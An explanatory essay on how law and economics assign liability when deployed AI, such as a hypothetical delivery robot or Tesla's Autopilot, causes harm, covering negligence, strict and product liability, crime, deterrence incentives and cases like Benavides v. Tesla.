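# How the law should classify harm caused by deployed AI: accident, crime or something else

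## What does the law have to decide when an AI system causes harm?

Liability rules determine who is legally responsible when an AI system injures someone, damages property or causes financial loss. Judges and legislatures developed most of these rules long before AI, for horses, factories, medicines and careless employees, and lawyers now apply them to chatbots and self-driving cars. In private law, the victim sues for money, often by alleging that the defendant committed a tort, or civil wrong. In criminal law, the state prosecutes, and a conviction can bring a fine or prison.

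Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, starts from the fact that AI has no legal personality. A court therefore has to look for a person or company behind the system, and which one depends on the type of claim.

An imaginary accident shows how much the legal category matters. A small delivery firm uses wheeled robots to carry groceries through a city. It bought them from a manufacturer, which had installed driving software that another company wrote. The software company is usually called the developer, because it builds the AI system, and the delivery firm is called the deployer, because it puts the system to work. A user is the person who operates a system, but this robot drives itself. One evening a robot swerves into a cycle lane, without anyone having told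 it to, and knocks down a cyclist. She breaks her leg, and her losses, including two months' wages and a wrecked bicycle, come to £40,000.

### Negligence

The default claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The cyclist has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to look out for people in her position; that it breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable firm would have done; that the breach caused her injury; and that she suffered actual damage. Merely being startled by the robot would not be enough.

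In common-law countries such as England and the United States, she must prove each of these on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not. The same standard applies to the other civil claims she might bring.

Her most obvious claim is against the delivery firm, which owes a duty of care to people on the streets where it runs its robots. She might show that it breached this duty by running them with dirty cameras or ignoring complaints about them. She could also sue the developer, though its duty to her is less certain. If she wins, the losing company or its insurer pays compensatory damages, which are meant to make good her loss. The firm's best defence is that it took reasonable care. It could also argue contributory negligence, meaning that she was partly to blame. If she was riding without lights, for example, an English court would reduce her damages to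 reflect her share of the blame.

Reasonable care is a powerful defence when the machine is an AI. The Law Commission considers a similar accident, in which a thoroughly tested household robot injures a baby and no one can discover why. The makers would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because in negligence even a very unlikely harm can be foreseeable and the exact mechanism does not matter. A robot moving around a home could foreseeably hurt a baby there. But makers who took all reasonable precautions did not breach their duty of care, even if the harm was foreseeable, so the family would recover nothing from them in negligence.

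### Product liability and strict liability

Product liability holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by a defective product. Here the cyclist sues the companies that made the robot rather than the delivery firm. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the manufacturer of the robot and the developer of a defective software component are both liable. She does not have to show that either was careless, but she must prove a defect (roughly, that the robot was less safe than people have a right to expect), her damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought forward by one day. The 1985 directive still covers older robots.

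The directive covers the injury to her leg and her lost wages, and also her bicycle, unless she is a courier who uses it only for work. The manufacturer has a defence if it can prove that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove that defence in some circumstances. It has no defence if the fault came from a later software update that it controlled, and no contract can take away her claim. The directive would not normally apply to the delivery firm, but the firm would count as a manufacturer if it had substantially modified the robots before sending them out.

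British and American rules help her less. The law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a summary of English law on AI harm, notes that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally applies to AI only inside a physical product. The Act covers the robot, but probably not a route-planning app. Herbosch (2025) explains in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that most harmful AI outputs come from training, so US courts usually treat them as design defects, meaning faults in how a product was conceived that are present in every copy. Courts commonly judge design defects by weighing the product's risks against its usefulness, which brings back much of the argument about whether the developer was careful.

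Strict liability means liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. The European product rule is one version, though the victim must still prove a defect. A stricter version drops that requirement too. American law, for example, makes people who keep an animal they know to be abnormally dangerous pay for the harm it does, however well they guarded it. If a legislature passed a similar rule for street robots, the cyclist would have to prove only that the robot hit her and what she lost. The delivery firm would have to pay even if it had run its fleet perfectly, and it would have few defences, such as showing that she rode into the robot on purpose.

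English law has no general rule of this kind for AI, according to a July 2026 statement on AI harm by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice. The statement does not bind courts, but judges are likely to consult it. It does include an intermediate form of liability, the non-delegable duty, which a firm cannot shed by handing the job to someone else. *You could be liable for not using AI*, by the barrister Mandagere (2026), lists the statement's examples: employers, hospitals, and those whose operations on the highway create dangers for the people using it. It is an open question whether a delivery robot on its ordinary rounds belongs in the highway group, but if a court put it there, the firm could be liable for a software fault even though it had been careful itself.

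### Vicarious liability and contract

Suppose the firm had sent a human courier, who rode carelessly into the cyclist. The cyclist would not have to show that the firm itself did anything wrong, because vicarious liability makes one party, such as an employer, liable for wrongs that another commits while acting for it. The firm would have to pay unless it could show that the courier had committed no tort or was not acting for the firm at the time.

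If the courier is a robot, that claim disappears. A robot is not a person and cannot commit a tort, so there is no wrong for the employer to answer for. The firm would still be liable for a human employee's mistake, for instance if someone it paid to watch the robots by video link fell asleep. Lim and Morgan (2024), in *Tort Law and AI*, object that victims should not lose rights because a company has replaced its staff with machines that pose the same level of risk, and they favour a statutory form of vicarious liability for AI. The objection is hard to answer from the cyclist's point of view, because her injury is the same whether a person or a robot hit her.

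The cyclist has no contract with any of the companies, so a contract claim would not help her. Contracts matter when the companies dispute who should finally bear the £40,000. A company suing in contract must prove a promise, a breach and a resulting loss, but usually not carelessness. If the manufacturer had promised the delivery firm that its robots could detect cyclists in the dark, the firm could try to recover what it had paid her. The manufacturer might then make a similar claim against the developer. The usual defence is a contract term, such as one that caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce expects contract to be the main way of dividing liability among the companies that supply and use AI. A&O Shearman also warns of a "squeezed middle" of businesses that must pay their customers but cannot recover the money from their own suppliers.

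### Crime

In a criminal case the state brings the charge, and in common-law countries the prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than the balance of probabilities. Most crimes also require mens rea, a guilty state of mind, which may be intent, knowledge, recklessness or criminal negligence. The firm's manager would have acted with intent if he had steered the robot at the cyclist. Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, is more plausible. The manager would be reckless if he had read logs showing that the robots repeatedly failed to detect cyclists after dusk, and had kept sending them out. Criminal negligence covers a manager who never noticed the risk but whose conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of him.

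Ordinary carelessness is enough to win a civil case but is usually not a crime. Road traffic law contains exceptions, such as the English offence of causing death by careless driving.

The defendant could be the manager or the firm. A company has no mind, so prosecutors generally have to attribute a particular person's acts and state of mind to it. That is fairly easy in a firm of five people where the owner reads the logs, and much harder in a large developer where one team saw the fault and another approved the release. The defendant can deny the state of mind or raise a reasonable doubt about any other part of the charge. A conviction could mean prison for the manager or a fine for the firm. The fine goes to the state, so the cyclist would still need a compensation order or a civil claim to recover her £40,000.

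### Compensation, deterrence and punishment

Liability has three main aims. Compensation covers the victim's loss, deterrence gives people a reason to be careful, and punishment marks conduct as wrong. In the robot case, a legal response that serves one of these aims can easily fail to serve the others.

If the delivery firm has £5,000 in the bank and no insurance, it is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the damages a court would award. The cyclist wins £40,000 but collects only £5,000. The firm had little reason to fear the other £35,000, because it was never going to pay it. Insurance would compensate the cyclist, but the firm itself would then lose little, so deterrence would depend on whether the insurer charges careless firms more.

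The cyclist can also be paid in full without the fault being fixed. If the fault is in the software and only the delivery firm pays, the developer has no financial reason to fix it unless contracts pass the cost back to the developer. How each rule affects what companies spend on safety is as much an economic question as a legal one.

Punishment does not exactly match either of the other aims. A strict liability rule compensates the cyclist even when nobody behaved badly and there is nothing to punish. A reckless manager whose robot narrowly misses her deserves blame, but the cyclist has no loss to compensate. Some courts, particularly American ones, can add punitive damages to compensation in order to punish and deter, which leaves the victim with more than she lost. A criminal fine leaves less for her to collect, because it comes out of the same limited funds.

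### Why AI strains the categories

The law can start from the courier's bad riding, but no human chose the robot's swerve. In *Acting with AI*, a paper on tort claims over AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves), Yao (2026) observes that the user may not have fully chosen the harmful course of action and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. This is a serious obstacle for criminal law, because a prosecutor has to find the guilty mind in some earlier human decision.

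Civil courts have more flexibility in assigning liability. A defendant might argue that the robot's unpredicted act was an intervening cause, an event that breaks the chain between the defendant's carelessness and the injury. The UK taskforce compares AI with a child, whose deliberate acts usually do not break the chain. California's AB 316 goes further by barring a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from using the system's autonomy alone as a defence. Defendants therefore cannot simply blame the machine, but, as Yao notes, the law does not settle how the humans involved should share the damages.

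The cyclist may also never learn why the robot swerved. The Law Commission points out that even a system's designers may be unable to explain a particular output, that the technical records may be trade secrets, and that a victim will probably need expensive expert evidence. Suppose the best her expert can say is that careful training would have given the robot a 30% chance of braking in time. On the balance of probabilities she loses, because the accident would probably have happened anyway. Herbosch suggests borrowing a method that courts use in medical malpractice, which awards the total loss multiplied by the probability that the carelessness caused it:

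0.3 × £40,000 = £12,000

English courts can read the evidence in a claimant's favour when the defendant's own breach made the proof difficult. The taskforce suggests extending this to AI developers who failed to record inputs that they should have recorded. The European directive already has a rule for claims that are hard to prove. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely, the court must presume it, though the company may try to rebut the presumption.

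Even a victim who knows what went wrong may not know whose fault it was. One company may collect the training data, another train the underlying model, a third adapt it for driving and a fourth write the software around it, before anyone tests the robot or puts it on the street. These companies may be in different countries. The delivery firm could have kept its robots indoors, but it had little say in their design. The company that labelled the pictures of cyclists greatly influenced the swerve, but it is so remote from the victim that a court might find it owed her no duty. The taskforce thinks the developer of a narrow application may owe a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, hard to spot and harmful. It thinks a duty is unlikely for the developer of a general-purpose model that someone puts to an unforeseeable use. The European directive partly eases the victim's problem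 by making the liable companies jointly and severally liable, so she can collect the whole sum from any one of them and leave them to settle their shares.

It is uncertain how well existing legal categories will work for harm caused by AI. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) accept that victims can already use tort, contract and criminal law. They doubt that this is adequate, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk, and responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users. AI agents that work with less human oversight add to the uncertainty. The taskforce, by contrast, considers the difficulties no greater than those of earlier technologies, though it concedes that courts may struggle to hold providers of more autonomous AI liable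 unless tort law develops. The EU withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, and in October 2026 its lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as coping. The taskforce asked whether English courts can reach an answer with the rules they have. They can, but the answer will sometimes be that nobody is liable. If the delivery firm and the developer were both careful and no one can establish a defect, the cyclist pays the £40,000 herself. Bengio and colleagues discuss liability among the market failures that may lead companies to spend too little on reducing risk, so for them that outcome is part of the problem. The Law Commission adds that plenty of harm done by humans also goes uncompensated, and that a gap needs filling only if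 it defeats the purposes of liability.

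## How does each kind of liability change what a company spends on safety?

Economists treat liability as a cost of causing accidents. The more a company expects to pay, the more it will spend on preventing them. The expected cost depends on the legal rule, how much money the company has, and whether its victims can find it. Economists usually assume that a company adds up its expected costs and picks the cheapest option. Real companies don't always behave this way, and only data can show whether liability has made their products safer, but the assumption makes it easy to see when each rule gives a company enough reason to spend on safety and when it doesn't.

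### The Hand formula

To decide a negligence case, a court needs some idea of how much care is reasonable. The best-known answer comes from a case about the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour that sank in New York harbour in January 1944. It broke loose from a pier after men from a tug had adjusted the mooring lines, then drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew that it was leaking. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke away.

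The appeals judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Hand applied his formula without numbers. He noted that the harbour was crowded, that wartime traffic kept the barges constantly moving, and that an attendant must be allowed ashore sometimes. He concluded that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

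Unlike the choice of whether to keep an attendant aboard, testing is a matter of degree. The formula therefore has to be applied to each extra amount of testing, comparing its cost with the expected harm it removes. Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss.

### One accident and three levels of testing

Suppose a firm both builds and runs street robots, so it has nobody else to blame for an accident. A serious accident, such as a robot forcing a bus off the road, costs $10m. Without extra testing, the firm has a 10% chance of one each year. Spending $0.3m a year on testing cuts the chance to 4%, and spending $0.8m cuts it to 2%. The firm's circumstances differ in the lower rows of the table.

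| $m a year | No extra testing | $0.3m of testing | $0.8m of testing | Firm's cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident | 10% | 4% | 2% | |
| Expected harm | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | |
| Cost to society (testing plus expected harm) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | |
| Firm's cost under strict liability | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | $0.3m |
| Firm's cost under negligence | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.80 | $0.3m |
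| Strict liability, firm owns only $2m | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.84 | No testing |
| Negligence, firm owns only $2m | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 | No testing |
| Strict liability, one accident in three traced | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.87 | No testing |
| Same, with tripled damages | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | $0.3m |
| Negligence, one accident in three traced | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.80 | $0.3m |

The middle option is best for society. The first $0.3m removes $0.6m of expected harm, so a firm that does not spend it is careless. The next $0.5m removes only another $0.2m of expected harm, so reasonable care does not require it. A court that compared the total cost of $0.8m with the original $1.0m of expected harm would wrongly demand the most expensive testing.

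Both rules lead the firm to choose the middle option, spending $0.3m on testing. Under strict liability it pays for its testing and for every accident, so its costs are the same as society's. Under negligence it pays for accidents only if it was careless, so skipping the tests costs it $1.0m a year in expected damages, while spending $0.3m frees it from liability. Spending $0.8m would not reduce its liability any further.

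The firm bears the remaining $0.4m of expected harm under strict liability, while the victims bear it under negligence. Under product liability, who bears it depends on the test used. The usual American test weighs a design's risk against its usefulness, and a developer whose design passes pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, much like a careful firm under negligence. The European test puts the developer closer to strict liability.

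### How much the robots run

Suppose the fleet earns $0.5m a year before testing costs. With the right amount of testing, society's balance is

$0.5m − $0.3m − $0.4m = −$0.2m

so it would be better if the robots stayed in the depot. Under negligence the firm ignores the last $0.4m, makes a profit of $0.2m and keeps them running. Under strict liability it would lose $0.2m, so it stops.

Strict liability and negligence differ in how they affect a firm's activity level, meaning how much of a risky thing it does, as distinct from how carefully it does it. Shavell (1980) worked out the general case in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, using the example of a motorist who always drives with due care. Under negligence he never pays for the pedestrians he hits, because courts consider how he drove but not whether the trip was worth making. He will therefore go for a drive on a whim, although each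 extra mile adds to the risk for pedestrians. For a business, the effect comes through prices. Under negligence, careful taxi drivers have no accident costs to pass on, so fares are too low and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of accidents, and demand falls.

In principle, a court could make up for this by requiring more care than the table justifies, which would make the activity less profitable. Shavell shows that some extra strictness is usually worthwhile, but it makes every careful firm overspend on testing, including those whose robots are well worth running.

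The case for strict liability is weaker when the victims are customers. Diners who knew a restaurant's exact risk of food poisoning would weigh it along with the price of the meal, and would eat there the right number of times under either rule. If they misjudge the risk, only strict liability leads them to do so, and only if money can fully compensate for the harm. The argument is therefore strongest for bystanders, and for customers of a product too new for them to judge its danger.

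Victims also choose their own activity levels. A motorist deciding how much to drive and a pedestrian deciding how far to walk would each have to bear all the accident losses to weigh them properly, but they cannot both bear the whole of the same loss. Shavell proved that no liability rule can give both of them the right incentive. Strict liability is better when reducing the injurer's activity matters more than reducing the victim's. That seems true of delivery robots and cyclists, though this is a judgement about streets and doesn't follow from his proof. His model also leaves out the cost of running the courts and who ends up richer or poorer.

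### Firms that cannot pay

Now suppose the firm owns only $2m and pays for testing out of its income. A $10m judgment would cost it only $2m. Skipping the tests exposes it to a 10% chance of losing that $2m, an expected cost of $0.2m. Testing costs $0.3m, so the firm skips the tests under both rules.

This is the judgment-proof problem. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed mathematically that a firm needs more assets to have a financial reason to take care under strict liability than under negligence. For the robot firm, testing removes all liability under negligence, so it is worth its $0.3m cost once 10% of the firm's assets exceeds that amount, which happens above $3m. Under strict liability, testing only cuts the chance of paying damages from 10% to 4%, so the firm needs more than $5m before the saving covers the cost. A firm worth $4m would test its robots under negligence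 but not under strict liability.

That ranking assumes, as Shavell did, that care is effort that does not use up the firm's money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later article, shows that when care costs money, strict liability can produce more of it than negligence. For the robot firm, if testing comes out of the assets available to pay victims, the threshold under strict liability falls only from $5m to $4.8m, and negligence still does better.

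Strict liability also loses its main advantage when a firm has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. The firm with $2m can run its untested fleet, earn $0.5m, expect to pay $0.2m in damages and keep $0.3m, while society loses $0.5m a year.

The firm will probably not solve this by buying insurance, because four-fifths of the premium on $10m of cover would pay for liability that it could never have met anyway. A legislature could make insurance compulsory. An insurer that could check the testing would charge $1.0m for an untested fleet and $0.4m for a tested one, so the firm would test its robots, and would shut the fleet down if the fleet earned only $0.5m. But if the insurer could not tell whether the firm had tested, testing would not lower the premium, so the firm would have no reason to do it. It might then take less care than if its own assets were at stake. Shavell gives the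 example of a nuclear power company whose insurer cannot tell how well it trains its operators.

A law could instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* that such a rule can shut out firms that ought to be operating. A $10m minimum would exclude a small firm even if it was profitable and willing to pay $0.4m a year for the harm it was likely to cause. The law could also extend liability to someone richer, such as a parent company, but that makes the robots safer only if the parent has some control over how the firm runs them.

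### Accidents that nobody traces

A firm can also escape liability because the victim never finds it, and may not even know that an AI system was involved. Suppose the firm is rich again, but victims trace only one accident in three. Under strict liability, its expected damages fall to a third. Testing still costs $0.3m but now saves the firm only $0.2m in damages, so it is no longer worthwhile for the firm.

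The remedy is to multiply damages by the inverse of the chance of being caught, here three:

$10m ÷ ⅓ = $30m

When the firm pays three times the loss a third of the time, its expected costs return to their original level. In this example, damages of one and a half times the loss would be enough to make the firm test, but only the full multiplier makes it bear the whole expected cost of accidents. It must bear that whole cost to decide correctly whether to run the fleet at all. Bentham argued similarly two centuries ago that the less certain a punishment is, the more severe it should be.

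Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, conclude that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. American courts instead consider how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is, which Polinsky and Shavell see as in tension with deterrence. They also accept punitive damages as a way to take away the gains from malicious acts. Some scholars would also use them against firms that risk a catastrophe.

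Even without a multiplier, negligence works better here. If the firm skips testing, it expects to pay $0.33m in damages, while $0.3m of testing removes all its liability. Testing therefore saves the firm only about $0.03m. If victims traced only one accident in four, the expected damages would fall to $0.25m and the firm would skip the tests.

Higher damages help when injurers might not be caught, but not when they cannot pay. A firm that owns $2m can lose no more than $2m, whether the award is $10m or $30m. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that other writers had treated the two as a single problem. They look alike in the table because the firm pays only part of the harm in both cases.

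### Care that a court cannot see

Negligence has worked well in the example so far because the court knows exactly how much testing the firm did and how much it should have done. Shavell made the same assumption in 1980 to simplify the exposition.

Suppose $0.1m of the $0.3m pays for standard test drives, which leave reports, and the other $0.2m pays engineers to look for rare failures, such as a cyclist coming out from behind a parked van in the rain. Test drives alone cut the chance of an accident to 8%. If the court can check only the reports, a firm liable only for negligence does the drives, skips the search and pays nothing when someone gets hurt. The cost to society is $0.9m instead of $0.7m. A strictly liable firm does both, because it pays for accidents regardless of what the court can check.

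Courts find it even harder to judge research that a firm never did. In a negligence case, the victim has to identify a precaution the firm should have taken. This is easy if a camera was dirty, but nobody can say what the missing research would have discovered. Suppose engineers think a $0.2m project has an even chance of halving the remaining 4% risk. Under strict liability that is worth $0.1m a year to the firm, so the project pays for itself after two years. Under negligence the firm pays nothing for those accidents, so the project saves it nothing. The firm might even regret a success, because a cheap fix that everyone knows about becomes part of reasonable care.

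With new technology, nobody knows how much each precaution reduces the risk. *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of a 1980 article by the economist Rizzo, reports his argument that technological change makes efficiency an impossible goal for tort law, and that strict liability is therefore preferable to negligence. His case for strict liability has force for AI even if efficiency remains the goal. A court applying the Hand formula to a new robot has to estimate how much each kind of testing would have reduced the risk. Under strict liability only the firm has to make that estimate, and it usually knows its own product best, although it may still guess badly.

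Courts can recover some of the missing information. If judges treated missing logs as evidence against the developer, as the UK taskforce suggests, firms would have a reason to keep records. A court's mistakes also do less damage than one might expect. If it wrongly required $0.8m of testing, the firm would instead spend $0.3m and pay for its accidents, because that would cost $0.7m in total. The firm would then behave as if it were strictly liable. A smaller error, such as a standard of $0.5m, would make the firm overspend.

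### When economists recommend fines or prison

Becker (1968) revived the economic study of crime and argued that fines are the best punishment wherever feasible. A fine moves money from the offender to everyone else, so society loses almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting it. Prison requires guards and buildings and takes up the prisoner's time. In his model, if every offender is fined, the fine should equal the harm done plus the cost of catching and convicting the offender. Some people object that this lets offenders buy the right to commit crimes. Becker replied that every punishment is a price, and that a prison sentence is a price paid in time rather than money.

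In *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, Shavell (1985) built his account of criminal law on the point that fines fail when the harm exceeds what the offender owns. Prison is useful when the penalty needed to deter someone is larger than his assets. Until then, it is cheaper to raise the monetary penalty.

For the firm with $2m, testing costs $0.1m a year more than the firm expects to lose by skipping the tests. An accident happens in one year out of ten, so a penalty that applies only after an accident would have to exceed $1m to make testing the cheaper choice. The firm could not pay that penalty, even as a criminal fine, because the victims would already have taken all its money. But a court could fine the owner personally, if he is rich enough, or send him to prison. The threat of prison would change his decision if he would pay more than $1m to avoid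 it.

If the state can check the testing directly, a cheaper alternative is to fine the firm for skipping tests, whether or not anyone got hurt. A fine of a little over $0.1m a year would be enough to make the firm do them, and the firm could afford it. But the state would need an inspector who knows which tests matter, and courts and insurers lack that information.

Becker suggests why criminal lawyers care so much about mens rea while economists writing about pollution hardly mention it. A fine equal to the harm works whatever the offender was thinking. The right prison sentence, however, depends on how strongly people respond to the threat, and premeditation is a clue to that. Because prison is expensive, it also makes sense to reserve it for people who could have been deterred and whose conduct was not worthwhile. Otherwise society would pay to imprison managers who had taken care but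 whose robots caused harm anyway.

Punishing the company is less precise because, as Polinsky and Shavell note, shareholders and customers often bear the cost of punitive damages while the guilty employees go unpunished. Very harsh penalties can also backfire because, as Becker observed, they may make judges and juries unwilling to convict.

### Over-deterrence and justice

Strict liability can stop a firm from doing something worthwhile. The calculation for the fleet earning $0.5m counted only the firm's earnings. Suppose the robots also provide $0.3m a year of benefits to people who pay nothing for them, by taking vans off the road and showing other engineers what works. The fleet is then worth $0.1m a year to society, but a strictly liable firm still loses $0.2m and shuts it down. Under negligence, the firm would keep it running. An AI developer whose discoveries other companies copy could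 make the same complaint on a larger scale.

The usual reply is that the state should pay for the benefits directly. With a $0.3m subsidy, the strictly liable firm would make $0.1m, keep the fleet running and still have a full incentive to test it. Negligence also works as a hidden subsidy, but the people hit by robots pay for it, and it grows with the number of accidents instead of the size of the benefits. The reply is convincing if a legislature will fund the subsidy. Otherwise, the choice is between losing some useful technology and leaving some victims uncompensated, and the better option depends on figures that are hard to find for a new industry.

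The other objection is that deterrence is the wrong thing to focus on. Many legal philosophers see tort law as a matter of justice between two people. On this view, the firm owes compensation to the cyclist in particular because it injured her, whereas deterrence would only require the firm to pay someone, even the state. The damages multiplier looks especially odd, since it makes the firm pay one victim for accidents that happened to two others.

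Economists can partly explain why damages should go to the victim. The money gives her a reason to sue, and courts learn about most accidents through lawsuits. Fairness does not clearly favour negligence over strict liability, because it seems unfair for a firm to profit from a risk while the people it injures bear the losses. Shavell's comparison of the two rules deliberately set fairness aside, so it cannot show that either rule is just. The economic and fairness approaches differ most when a careful firm injures a stranger. An economist asks whether making the firm pay would change what it does next year, but the stranger may reasonably think that this has little to do with what the firm owes her.

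## Who answers for a crash when the car was driving itself?

Unlike the street robot in the earlier examples, most cars that can drive themselves still have someone in the driver's seat, and that person's responsibility is usually the first legal question. How far the law should focus on the driver depends partly on how much of the driving the car was doing. On the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, which the car industry uses, Tesla's Autopilot is Level 2. It steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road at all times and take over when necessary. A robotaxi is Level 4, which means it drives itself within a certain area or in certain conditions and needs no one at the wheel.

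### A driver convicted, a carmaker not charged

On 29 December 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, meaning far worse than ordinary carelessness. He pleaded no contest. He had faced more than seven years in prison, but in June 2023 a judge gave him two years' probation. He later had to pay the victims' families $23,000.

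Prosecutors did not charge Tesla. The person behind the wheel of a Level 2 car is legally the driver, so at trial the state would have had to show how badly Riad drove, but not what the software did or why. To convict Tesla, it would have had to prove a guilty state of mind within the company.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Civil courts can divide the blame, and a federal jury in Miami did so after a similar crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida described the facts in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which sent the case to trial. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

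The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no warning and did not brake. It went straight through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He settled with the plaintiffs, which left Tesla as the only defendant.

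The plaintiffs relied on strict product liability and alleged three faults in the design:

- Drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for. The owner's manual reserved its steering function for highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could switch it on along a country road with a stop sign. The plaintiffs said that Cadillac's rival system already refused to work outside its intended roads.
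- Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. In three months McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew the system because he was not paying attention. He often got it back by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again. On the night of the crash he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.
- The car detected the Tahoe and neither braked nor alerted him in time.

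They also argued that the warnings were inadequate, partly because drivers had to find the manual on the car's touchscreen. Judge Beth Bloom let the design and warning claims go to trial. She dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

Tesla blamed the crash on McGee alone. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. The car had displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while he did so, but the plaintiffs disputed that pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency braking. A driver's use of the accelerator was also at issue outside Florida, in a crash where a Model 3 ploughed into a Texas family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's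 *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida held that these concessions did not defeat the claim, because a crash can have several legal causes and a defect need only be a substantial one. McGee testified that he expected the car to avoid a collision, and the experts said that Autopilot's design makes drivers complacent, so a jury could reasonably infer that he would otherwise have paid more attention.

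In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129m, so Tesla's share of compensatory damages was

0.33 × $129m = $42.57m

The jury added $200m in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60m, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Tesla had successfully blamed the driver before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. *Benavides* was the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the victim was outside the car. Jurors may feel that a drunk driver has only himself to blame, but they cannot say that about a woman standing beside a parked car. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against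 Tesla* (2025) suggested that the company could no longer rely on juries to accept that the driver was to blame.

### The appeal and the size of the award

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which backs Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

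Tesla's supporters say the verdict punishes a company for offering a safety feature. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, calls this an "innovation tax". It argues that nobody would expect an ordinary car to monitor its driver by camera, and that Tesla might have faced less liability if it had left Autopilot out. It adds that automatic braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for hazards that don't exist and cause other crashes.

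The point about leaving Autopilot out is fair, but that incentive would be bad only if Autopilot prevents more harm than it causes. Emergency braking has a good record, but there is much less evidence for systems that steer while the driver watches. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found little sign in 2024 that they prevent crashes. The plaintiffs told the trial court that they were demanding a far less deadly car, not a perfect one, and that Tesla could easily have built it.

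The dispute over punitive damages is partly about Tesla's state of mind. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which its courts compare to manslaughter. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, argues that a company cannot meet that description if it met industry standards, kept improving its warnings and was less to blame than the driver. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, another case about a death involving Autopilot. The estate argued that Tesla had put profit and market share ahead of safety, but the Florida District Court of Appeal (2025) refused to allow punitive damages.

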